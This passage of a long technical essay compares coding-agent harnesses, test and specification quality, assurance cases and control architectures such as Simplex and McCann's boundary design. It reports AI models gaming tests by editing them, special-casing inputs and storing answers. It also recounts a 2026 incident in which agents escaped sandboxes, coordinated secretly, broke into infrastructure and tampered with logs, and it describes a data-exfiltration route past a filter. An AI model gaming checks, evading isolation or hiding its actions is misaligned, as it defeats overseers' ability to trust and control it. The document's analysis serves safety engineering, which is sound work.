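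| *SWE-Serve* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mini-SWE-Agent, Codex | Mini-SWE-Agent ahead by 1.9 points |
| *SWE-Serve* | Claude Opus 5 | Mini-SWE-Agent, Claude Code | Mini-SWE-Agent ahead by 5.7 points |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | Five harnesses | 27.0 points between best and worst |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Five harnesses | 11.1 points |
| Hu and colleagues, issue repair | Qwen3.7-Max | Mini-SWE-Agent, OpenCode | OpenCode ahead by 2.7 points |
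| Hu and colleagues, issue repair | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The same two | OpenCode ahead by 0.6 points |

On issue repair, the differences are mostly small, and a larger harness is often no better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three larger harnesses, Codex, OpenHands and Pi, with Mini-SWE-Agent, using four models on 58 chains of coding requests. Mini-SWE-Agent did clearly better in five of the twelve comparisons, and the larger harnesses did clearly better in none.

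Results on Terminal-Bench show that strong models' performance can still depend on the harness. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, solving 36 of 63 tasks to Astra's 31, but lost to it in Pi by 19 to 38. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, but Opus's 17-task gap between the two harnesses is difficult to put down to chance.

Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger harness also depends on the type of task. It tended to help weaker models more on familiar repairs and stronger models more on open-ended tasks. On issue repair, OpenCode's lead fell steadily from six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, but among the DeepSeek models it helped the middle ones most and the weakest and strongest very little. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently benefited from the larger harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent, 51.7%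 in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code. On GitTaskBench, the weaker models in each family could not make use of OpenCode's extra features.

On research tasks, the choice of harness again mattered more with a stronger model, but the simplest harness did best. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), the weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every harness. With Claude Opus 4.7, the scores varied more, and a minimal harness beat both Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%).

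Almost all these harnesses let the model choose the steps, so the comparisons don't test program control. What varies is the tools, the handling of history, the limits and the error messages. To separate some of these effects, Hu and colleagues added components to Mini-SWE-Agent one at a time and measured the change on ProgramBench:

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
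| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Shortening the history | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |
| All components together | +7.4 points | +6.2 points |

The main model still decided what to do next in each version. The combined harness also included planning, stored instructions and general-purpose helpers, and it came within about two points of Claude Code. Better tools and specialised help can therefore improve results without a fixed order of steps. A harness can also make results worse, as shortening the history did here.

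Strong models' performance can depend on the harness in more general computer work too. On TUA-Bench, the terminal-use benchmark that includes the GIMP task, Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 scored 58.2 points out of 100 in Pi and 68.9 in Claude Code. The model chooses the steps in both harnesses, so this gap is not evidence about whether the model should choose them either.

The choice of harness affects cost more consistently than it affects success rates. Vats and Golev measured about 40 times as many tokens per solved task in OpenCode as in Goose, although part of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also solved fewer tasks.

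### Known stages and open-ended search

The case for program control is strongest when every job goes through the same stages and each stage has a good check. The COBOL translations and the telecom conversations that Vatsa and Eiers studied both fit this description. In both cases, program control saved money with little or no loss of quality.

Even when the stages are known and a program runs the right steps in the right order, it may still deliver a wrong result if the checks are weak. Lwin and Kumar expect fixed control to lose much of its advantage where validation is poor, and model control to suit work such as exploratory refactoring or discovering requirements.

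In open-ended work, the next useful step often depends on something the agent has just discovered. Vatsa and Eiers' controller worked well for telecom faults but could decide few of the turns in software repair. ProgramBench also requires a lot of exploration. When Qwen3.7-Max wrote its own version of `jq`, a data-processing tool, in Mini-SWE-Agent, it ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, but its version passed only 25% of the tests. For a calendar program, it ran the original only three times before writing its version, which passed 62%. With all of Hu and colleagues' components, it ran `jq` 43 times and passed 68%, and ran the calendar program 45 times and passed 75%. The model still chose what to investigate, but it had helpers for studying behaviour and comparing results.

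Many open-ended jobs still have a reliable check at the end, including the date parser fix if its tests cover both date formats. For such jobs, a program can run a whole agent as one step and do the final check itself. Scripting the search as well would make sense only if the project had many similar bugs, because someone has to write and maintain every branch of the script. A team with 382 COBOL programs can reuse one script across all of them.

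## Who writes the tests and specifications that the checks rely on?

A program can guarantee that a check runs, but not that the check tests for the right thing. Stop hooks, guards, proof checkers and monitors all compare the model's work with a specification that somebody wrote earlier. If the specification is wrong, every check that relies on it will be wrong too, whether the model or a program chose the steps.

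The error usually enters when someone turns an intention into something a computer can run. For example, the maintainers of the date project want day-first dates. They state this in one sentence in their documentation and illustrate it with a few examples in their tests. The examples can be wrong or too few even when the sentence is right.

### Accepting wrong code and rejecting right code

Suppose the only test of `parse_date` uses "25/12/2026" and expects 25 December. A parser that reads the month first, and switches to day first only when the month would be impossible, passes because there is no 25th month. The check therefore accepts wrong code, since the parser still reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April.

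Now suppose the test file imports a helper function called `split_day_first`, because the developer who wrote the test happened to use one in their own fix. A patch that repairs the parser without defining that function fails with an import error, even though the repair is correct.

When a check rejects correct code, the agent uses up attempts and often reports a failure, so someone may investigate. Accepting incorrect code gives no warning, because the pull request opens with every test passing. An outdated test that expects the month first in a date makes both errors, since it rejects code that reads the date correctly and accepts code that misreads it.

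### More retries, same quality

The earlier example, with invented figures, had a guard that accepts a correct patch on 10% of attempts and a wrong one on 2%, and rejects the rest. The share of accepted patches that are correct is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%.

The share of accepted patches that are correct does not depend on the number of attempts. The guard accepts a patch on attempt *k* with probability 0.88^(k−1) × 0.12, and correct patches make up five sixths of that probability for every *k*.

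| Attempts allowed | Correct patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | Reported failure | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 83% |
| 4 | 33% | 7% | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% | 83% |

Thompson's retry bound gives the number of attempts a workflow needs to get a pass. More attempts correspond to lower rows in this table, but only a better check or a better model changes the last column, the share of accepted patches that are correct. A check that accepts half as many wrong patches raises that share to 91%. On a harder job, where only 1% of attempts are correct and the check still accepts 2% of wrong ones, two out of three accepted patches are wrong.

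### When the model writes the tests

Thompson ran one experiment in which the model wrote the specification as well as the code. First it wrote tests from a short description, and a guard checked only that the tests were valid Python. Then it wrote code, and a guard ran those tests on it. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder each attempted six tasks 50 times.

The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of its runs, the 7B model in 57% and the 3B model in 36%. The simple tasks went well, but on the password validator the 14B model succeeded in only 14% of runs and the other two never did. Thompson found that the generated tests in the failed runs often contained wrong expectations, for example about the order of error messages when a password breaks several rules. The second step then had to satisfy a mistaken test.

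Three of the tasks resemble those in his single-step experiment, where the tests came from a person:

| Task | Model | Success with human-written tests | Success with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRU cache | 14B | 100% | 66% |
| LRU cache | 7B | 100% | 50% |
| LRU cache | 3B | 100% | 4% |
| Template engine | 14B | 100% | 68% |
| Template engine | 7B | 98% | 20% |
| Template engine | 3B | 42% | 2% |
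| Password validator | 14B | Corrupted data | 14% |
| Password validator | 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Password validator | 3B | 100% | 0% |

The task descriptions may differ between the two experiments, so the size of each drop is uncertain. Still, models that almost always passed someone else's tests for a password validator never passed the tests they wrote themselves.

These are mostly wrong rejections. The experiment could not detect wrong acceptances, because it counted a run as a success if the code passed the model's tests. In a sample run that Thompson prints, the task is to write a stack class with five methods, but the generated tests call only three of them. A class without the other two would have passed. The software that runs the tests can be faulty too. The version of the guard printed in the paper loads the test functions but never calls them, so it would accept any code that loads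 without an error. Since many runs failed, the experiment must have used a different version.

Thompson proposes stopping the workflow between the two steps until a person approves the tests. He left this check out of the experiment to measure what happens without it, so its benefit is unknown. The total review time depends on how often new tests are written. The experiment had 900 runs, and reading a new set of tests for each, at five minutes a set, would take 75 hours. If a person approved one set per task and every run reused it, six reviews would be enough. In a real project, that means roughly one review for each change in required behaviour, and the job has to wait until someone is free.

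The reviewer also has to see the tests and know the right answers. Thompson's printed code for this check shows only the first 500 characters, perhaps 15 lines, so the reviewer would miss a mistake further down. Nobody can tell that error messages are in the wrong order unless the description gives the right one.

### Tests written by people

Human authors make both kinds of mistake too. The best evidence comes from audits of SWE-bench Verified and its intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks take tasks from real projects and grade patches with tests based on those the developers wrote for the original change.

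SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of a careful review. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently examine each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit of 138 of them, with at least six engineers per problem. It found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 problems:

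| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests demand behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues, and the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Problems with unfair tests are likely to end up in that group, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the 500 problems are flawed, counting only the 82 found, because nobody audited the other 362. This selection method is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since those make problems easier to pass.

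OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews then covered only those 286. In one, coding agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and the group found 249 broken.

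This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers chose "the tests accept an incomplete fix" as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. The scores also suggest that models pass broken tasks. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%.

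Some models may have passed by guessing the unstated requirement or by having access to the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that its description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

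These flaws distort absolute scores more than comparisons between two harnesses with the same model, because the same tests grade both. In ordinary projects too, developers write the tests in a pull request to check the change they have just made, and those tests may be a poor specification for anyone who has to make the change from the description alone.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

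A mistaken test does more harm if the model will do anything to pass it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this tendency by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task. In the date project, this would mean changing the expected answer to 4 March while the documentation still specifies day-first dates. The researchers told the models to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so passing an altered test meant breaking the instructions.

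GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, single-function problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. The models cheated by changing the tests, writing code that treated the tested cases differently from all others, returning a value that counted as equal to whatever the test expected, or keeping track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of similar short problems, Opus 5.5 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 1.7%. On one set of 60 tasks, adding a sentence to the prompt cut Sonnet's passes from 22 to between one and eight, depending on the sentence.

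Allowing several submissions with feedback made the problem worse. Averaged over all the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, it raised success on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and passes on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. The rate of wrong acceptances therefore rose with retries, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that it stays constant.

Impossible tasks show what a model does when honest work cannot pass the tests, but not how often it does the same on tasks it could solve. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 solvable tasks in which an agent had to build a whole program, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For example, a database that passes tests of joining, grouping and filtering should also handle a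 query that does all three.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated them.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. When they inspected the programs by hand, however, deliberate attempts to cheat were rare. More often, the features worked alone but failed together, as in one database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Either way, the user gets a program that passes the check but does not work.

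A search that selects code by its test scores can select a program that cheats. In one case, an outer program repeatedly prompted Codex to improve a C compiler and kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program later kept a version that stored the answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. More search did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores on other tasks either.

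#### One model, 11 hours or 270

A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a success rate of 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

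| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The estimate is so sensitive partly because few tasks are long. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

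The highest estimate is what you would get from a test suite if nobody checked how the model passed. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR catching the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how much a model cheats.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

ImpossibleBench tested four changes that a designer can make without improving the tests themselves:

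| Change | Effect on passes that break the instructions | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the model | Almost none remain | The model also solves fewer ordinary tasks |
| Let the model read the tests but not change them | Fewer, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | The model can still write code that fits only the tested cases |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems | On repository tasks, it fell only from 66% to 54% |
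| Let the model stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Read-only tests are the easiest to justify because they take almost no effort and a harness can enforce them. In the date project, the maintainers' monitor already blocks changes to existing tests.

The result for hidden tests is partly automatic, because a model that can't see a faulty test has no information about which wrong answer would pass it. Hiding every test also removes the feedback that lets an agent correct itself. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and keep others for a final check, as SpecBench does. The hidden tests must stay out of the retry loop, because if the harness sends back their error messages after each failure, the agent can fit its code to those tests too.

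The option to stop and report matters most for workflows like Thompson's, in which the model cannot end a step early. A designer could add an exit that sends the job to a person, without letting the model declare the work finished. The program would lose a little control, and some models may use the exit on tasks they could have solved. Zhong and colleagues found that this drawback was fairly small.

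#### Separate authors

The case for having different people or models write the tests and the code rests mostly on reasoning. Suppose the author of the code misreads 10% of requests. If the same model writes the tests and repeats the misreading half the time, 5% of jobs pass with the wrong meaning. If a separate author writes them and repeats it only a tenth of the time, 1% do. Two calls to one model don't count as separate authors, because they tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Thompson never had a different model write the tests, so his experiment doesn't show how much separation helps.

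The SWE-bench tests had a separate author, and audits found that many of their flaws arose because that author knew things the task description didn't mention. Tests by a separate author can therefore accept less incorrect code but reject more correct code, unless the description contains everything the tests require.

Taking the expected outputs from an existing program avoids this mismatch. Lwin and Kumar used the outputs of the original COBOL programs to check their translations, so nobody had to decide what the right answer was. This works only when the new code should behave exactly like the old, bugs included, so the method can't be used for `parse_date`.

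#### Properties instead of examples

A property-based test checks that a rule, such as the round trip through `format_date`, holds for many generated inputs. The parser that passed the test for 25 December would fail this one when given 2 January. Code that handles only the tested cases also fails if the test generates new inputs on each run.

Neither ImpossibleBench nor SpecBench measured this remedy. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave agents more visible tests, including some that combined features, and left the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to nine on the database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that broader tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it. A property would probably have the same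 limit, because the model must still be able to write a good program after the property exposes a bad one.

#### People reading formal specifications

When a proof checker verifies code against a formal specification, the code can't pass by fitting a few examples, so most of the remaining risk is that the specification is wrong. Models are not yet reliable enough to write it alone. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for about half of the problems, so a person would have had to catch the mistakes in the rest.

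We know little about how well people would do this. SWE-bench Verified gives reason for caution, because at least 82 flawed problems remained after three experts had read each one. Those experts were reading tests and ordinary English, which are more familiar to most programmers than formal logic, although a specification can be much shorter than the code it describes.

Reviewers can test a specification as well as read it. They can work out what it requires for "03/04/2026" and compare that with the documentation. They can also check whether it allows a program they know is wrong, such as the parser that reads a date as day first only when it can't be month first. If it does, the specification is too weak, and reviewers learn this before anyone spends time on a proof.

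## What can be proved about a coding agent under each arrangement?

A buyer or regulator may want a guarantee about a coding agent as well as a success rate. The table below shows which guarantees each arrangement can support. "Provable" means someone can show before any run that the property will always hold, as long as the trusted base (the components the guarantee relies on) works correctly. "Sampling" means only trial runs can show how often the property holds. "Neither" means there is no proof and trial runs are a poor guide, because an attacker can look for conditions the trials left out.

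| Property | Model chooses every step | Program chooses the steps | Model in the environment | Sound verifier | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| The cost stays under a limit | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Steps happen in a required order | Sampling | Provable | Provable | Sampling | Provable |
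| No forbidden action takes effect | Sampling | Provable | Provable | Sampling | Provable |
| No protected data leaks | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Provable, if it tracks where data came from |
| The code is correct | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling | Provable, relative to the specification | Sampling |
| The agent completes the task | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling |

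The ratings assume that the harness limits the number of steps, the length of each step and the spending. They also assume that the agent has to read the protected data to do its job. If it doesn't, the harness can keep the data out of its reach, which prevents leaks under every arrangement.

Each "provable" depends on different components and assumptions:

| Arrangement | Trusted base | Main assumptions |
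|---|---|---|
| Model chooses every step | The harness's loop, counters and time limits | No command keeps running after the harness stops it |
| Program chooses the steps | The controlling program, and a sandbox for any code it runs | No step gives the model tools of its own |
| Model in the environment | The workflow program, its guards and the same kind of sandbox | The model's code can't change a guard or its verdict |
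| Sound verifier | The verifier, any translator it uses and the compiler | The specification is right, and the project runs the code that the verifier checked |
| Monitor | The monitor, and the software that supplies its facts | Every action with consequences passes through it, and its rules are complete |

The sandbox matters even when the model only returns text. To test a patch, the program has to run it, and the patch can then do anything the test process has permission to do.

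A cost limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a five-step workflow allows up to nine model calls per step, and each call can read at most 100,000 tokens and write at most 10,000. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each call costs at most $0.75, so the 45 calls cost at most $33.75. The cost of the computers that run the tests needs a separate limit.

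Trial runs can't prove that a coding agent never takes a forbidden action. If 300 runs contain no forbidden action, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean runs about 5% of the time (0.99^300). At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a year might see 100 forbidden actions.

### An assurance case for the date parser

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which the requirement is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

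Suppose the maintainers of the date project want to claim that no change reaches the main branch without passing the test suite. They set up a merge service, a small program on the shared server that adds approved changes to `main`. The claim then rests on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the merge service can change `main` | The server's access settings, and trial pushes from other accounts that the server refused | An administrator's account that can bypass the rule |
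| 2. The service accepts a version only if that exact version has a recorded pass | The service's code, and trials with failing and untested versions | A pass recorded before someone else's change reached `main` |
| 3. A recorded pass means that every test ran and passed | The test configuration, and a count of the tests in each run | A patch that makes the test program stop early and report success |
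| 4. The tests are the ones that the maintainers approved | A comparison of the test files with the approved copies | A helper file that the tests import and the agent can edit |

If all four are true, the claim follows, because any new version of `main` came through the merge service, which required a pass for that version, and the pass came from the complete, approved suite.

The second sub-claim is easy to get wrong because two branches can each pass the tests alone but fail when combined. For example, one branch might make `parse_date` read the day first, while another adds an importer for a second American supplier that relies on the old behaviour. The service therefore has to combine a branch with the current `main` and test the result before accepting it.

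None of this shows that the parser is correct. All four sub-claims can hold even if `main` contains the parser from the previous section, which passes the test for 25 December but reads 3 April as 4 March. To claim correctness, the maintainers would need a further sub-claim that the suite rejects every wrong parser, and the round-trip check would support only part of it.

The case also doesn't show that the agent is useful. An agent that never opens a pull request satisfies the claim, and so does one that fails to meet a security obligation that no test covers.

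### Replacing the model

The argument about `main` does not depend on the model, so the maintainers can switch models without rewriting the argument. The same is true of proofs about a controller or a monitor. LeanGuard's theorem, for example, covers any call that any model could propose.

A measured success rate applies only to the model it was measured with. The five-step workflow with nine attempts per step finishes 99% of the time with a model that passes half its attempts. If a cheaper model passes only 10% of attempts, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%, and the whole workflow finishes only about 9% of the time. With either model, the workflow makes at most 45 calls and the guards apply the same checks.

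The team therefore has to measure the success rate again, which can take many runs. If a new model succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. To detect a drop from 90% to 85% reliably, the team would need about 680 runs of each model, assuming the runs are independent.

Replacing the model can also weaken evidence about the controls. The first sub-claim relies partly on pushes that the server refused during trials. A more capable model may get past the access rule in a way the testers missed, even though the rule hasn't changed.

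#### Is a plan correct whatever the model?

Thompson's "generator independence" result is that a plan's correctness depends only on the guards and on whether the generator can eventually produce a valid artifact, not on how the generator works internally. The proof relies on the rule that only a guard's verdict can move the workflow forward.

This argument fully supports the part of the claim that no step can pass without its guard's approval. Whether the agent reaches the goal, however, depends on ε, the minimum chance that an attempt passes, which was effectively zero for the smallest model on the cache task.

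Thompson defines a solution as a policy that is guaranteed to reach the goal in a finite number of steps, given the assumption about ε. But if the number of attempts is limited, a single step can use them all up, so even a positive ε doesn't guarantee success. The plan's success therefore depends on which model the team uses, though not on the model's internal mechanism.

The proof also assumes that the artifact doesn't change while the guard examines it. This is reasonable for a parser, which only reads the code. But a guard that runs tests executes the code, so the proof must also assume that the code can't interfere with its own test.

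### Precedents in aircraft software and control systems

The aviation industry has long had to decide when to trust software that produces or checks other software. DO-178C is a 2011 standard for airborne software that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts as one way to comply with its rules. Its companion, DO-330, covers tools, the programs that engineers use during development, such as compilers and test runners.

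Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. Qualification is stricter for tools that could do more harm. A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, so it falls under the strictest of five levels when that software is the most critical kind. A tool that can only fail to detect an error usually falls under the least strict level.

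The rule supports trusting the verifier instead of the model. If engineers fully verify each patch, they don't have to qualify the model that wrote it. But verification here means much more than running a test suite. Few pull requests get the verification required for the most critical software, which includes reviews, tests derived from the requirements, and measurements of how much of the code and its logic those tests exercise.

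Qualifying the model itself would be difficult. DO-330 expects a tool to have stated requirements that engineers can test in a fixed configuration. Nobody can write such requirements for everything a general-purpose model might produce, and developers replace models every few months. The rule also concerns errors that a tool could introduce or miss, but a coding agent can do other harm while it works, such as deleting files on the shared server, even if its final patch is perfect.

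Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which addresses harm during operation. A complex controller with good performance normally runs a machine, while a decision module monitors the machine's state. If the machine is about to leave the region from which a simple, verified controller could recover it, the module switches to that controller. This lets engineers use a complex controller that they can't verify.

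Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a check determines whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow but verified program sorts the list again.

Software repair rarely has an equivalent of the slow program, because no simple, verified program can fix an arbitrary bug. The fallback for the date parser is to stop and leave `main` unchanged, which is safe but doesn't repair anything. Even stopping may be unsafe for an agent halfway through moving a database. The COBOL translations do have a working fallback, since a company could go back to the original program if its Python version failed.

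Simplex also needs a reliable way to tell when recovery is still possible. Engineers can calculate this for many machines from the laws of motion. No such calculation exists for an agent with internet access, and switching controllers cannot undo a password leak.

### *The Two Boundaries*

Simplex only works if the decision module can intervene before it is too late. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that most controls on AI agents can't meet a condition of this kind because of how the systems are built. One boundary encloses everything a system can do, and the other encloses everything its controls cover. Because different teams maintain them, the boundaries stop matching over time. Some actions then have no control, and some controls apply to actions the system can't perform.

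The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide for every program whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Suppose an agent writes a script that searches for a number meeting some condition and pushes to `main` if it finds one. To predict whether the script will push, a checker would have to determine whether the search ever succeeds, and no general method can do that for every such search.

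McCann proposes to separate computation from effects. Programs can compute anything, but they can only request actions, and a single component decides whether to carry out each request. That component only checks whether the request has the required permission, which an algorithm can always decide, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Adding these checks made no measurable difference to speed in a test system, where the median operation took 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without. A companion paper contains 454 theorems that the proof assistant Rocq has checked.

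The separation ensures that the system makes a decision about every action, but the decision can still be wrong. In McCann's example, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing. A filter checks the emails for sensitive data, so the agent puts the data in a web address and sends it through the browser. Under the proposed design, the browsing request would also need approval. But the agent has permission to browse, and the request has the right form. To refuse it, the approving component would have to recognise the hidden data or track where the address came from, and the separation alone does not enable it to do either. McCann accepts that such a system will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

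Rice's theorem also allows more checks than the paper's subtitle, *Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally*, suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can refuse whatever it can't decide, as LeanGuard does with shell commands. A monitor that waits for each action doesn't have to predict the program. McCann agrees that a system that can block actions can work, but calls it a governance boundary instead of a monitor.

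The paper also calculates that a monitor covering 99% of the possible routes to an effect would have a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent actions (1 − 0.99^100). This assumes that each action has a 99% chance of being covered because 99% of the routes are. But an ordinary agent may use the same few covered routes all day, and an attacker who finds an uncovered route can use it immediately.

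McCann says that developers can't add this separation to an existing system as a library or an extra layer. But AgentBouncer comes close to doing so, because it checks system calls beneath an existing coding agent.

### When isolation failed at OpenAI

Any guarantee that every action passes through a boundary assumes the agent has no way around that boundary. That assumption failed in July 2026, during a test of how well several OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it had never released, so the incident is weak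 evidence about how often a released product would do the same.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

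The isolation failed because the agents could communicate through a service that the sandboxes shared. In its technical report, OpenAI traces their first unexpected use of the service for this purpose to May, two months before the attack. An assurance case for the test would have needed the sub-claim that agents in different sandboxes can't communicate. The events in May had already disproved that sub-claim, but according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, nobody realised at the time what the agents were doing.

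Communication between agents also changes the risk. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in its sandbox. Among 1,200 isolated agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find it, but on average only about one agent can use it. If the agents can exchange messages, one discovery is enough for all 1,200 to use the flaw, which a test of a single agent would not reveal.

McCann's framework correctly identifies the danger of a route that the controls don't cover. But a proof that every request passes through a boundary describes the software as its designers understand it. The attack used a previously unknown flaw in the shared service, and a proof that assumed the service worked correctly would not have revealed it either.

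The attempts to tamper with logs also matter for the date parser, because the second and third sub-claims depend on recorded test results. The agent must not be able to write to the record of those results, even indirectly. Thompson's workflow keeps rejected artifacts in an append-only record in which unauthorised additions should leave visible breaks. That protection works only if the agent can't rewrite the whole record.

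Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the inquiry to one week of the agents' activity. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their warning that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

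OpenAI responded by reducing what it has to trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut standing privileges and tightened network restrictions. It also expanded automatic monitoring of its models, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to either show that it is a false alarm or pause the activity. Monitoring of this kind can shorten an attack but not prevent one, because the harmful action may have taken effect by the time staff intervene.

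Isolation failed again in September, when an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Safety cases before training continues

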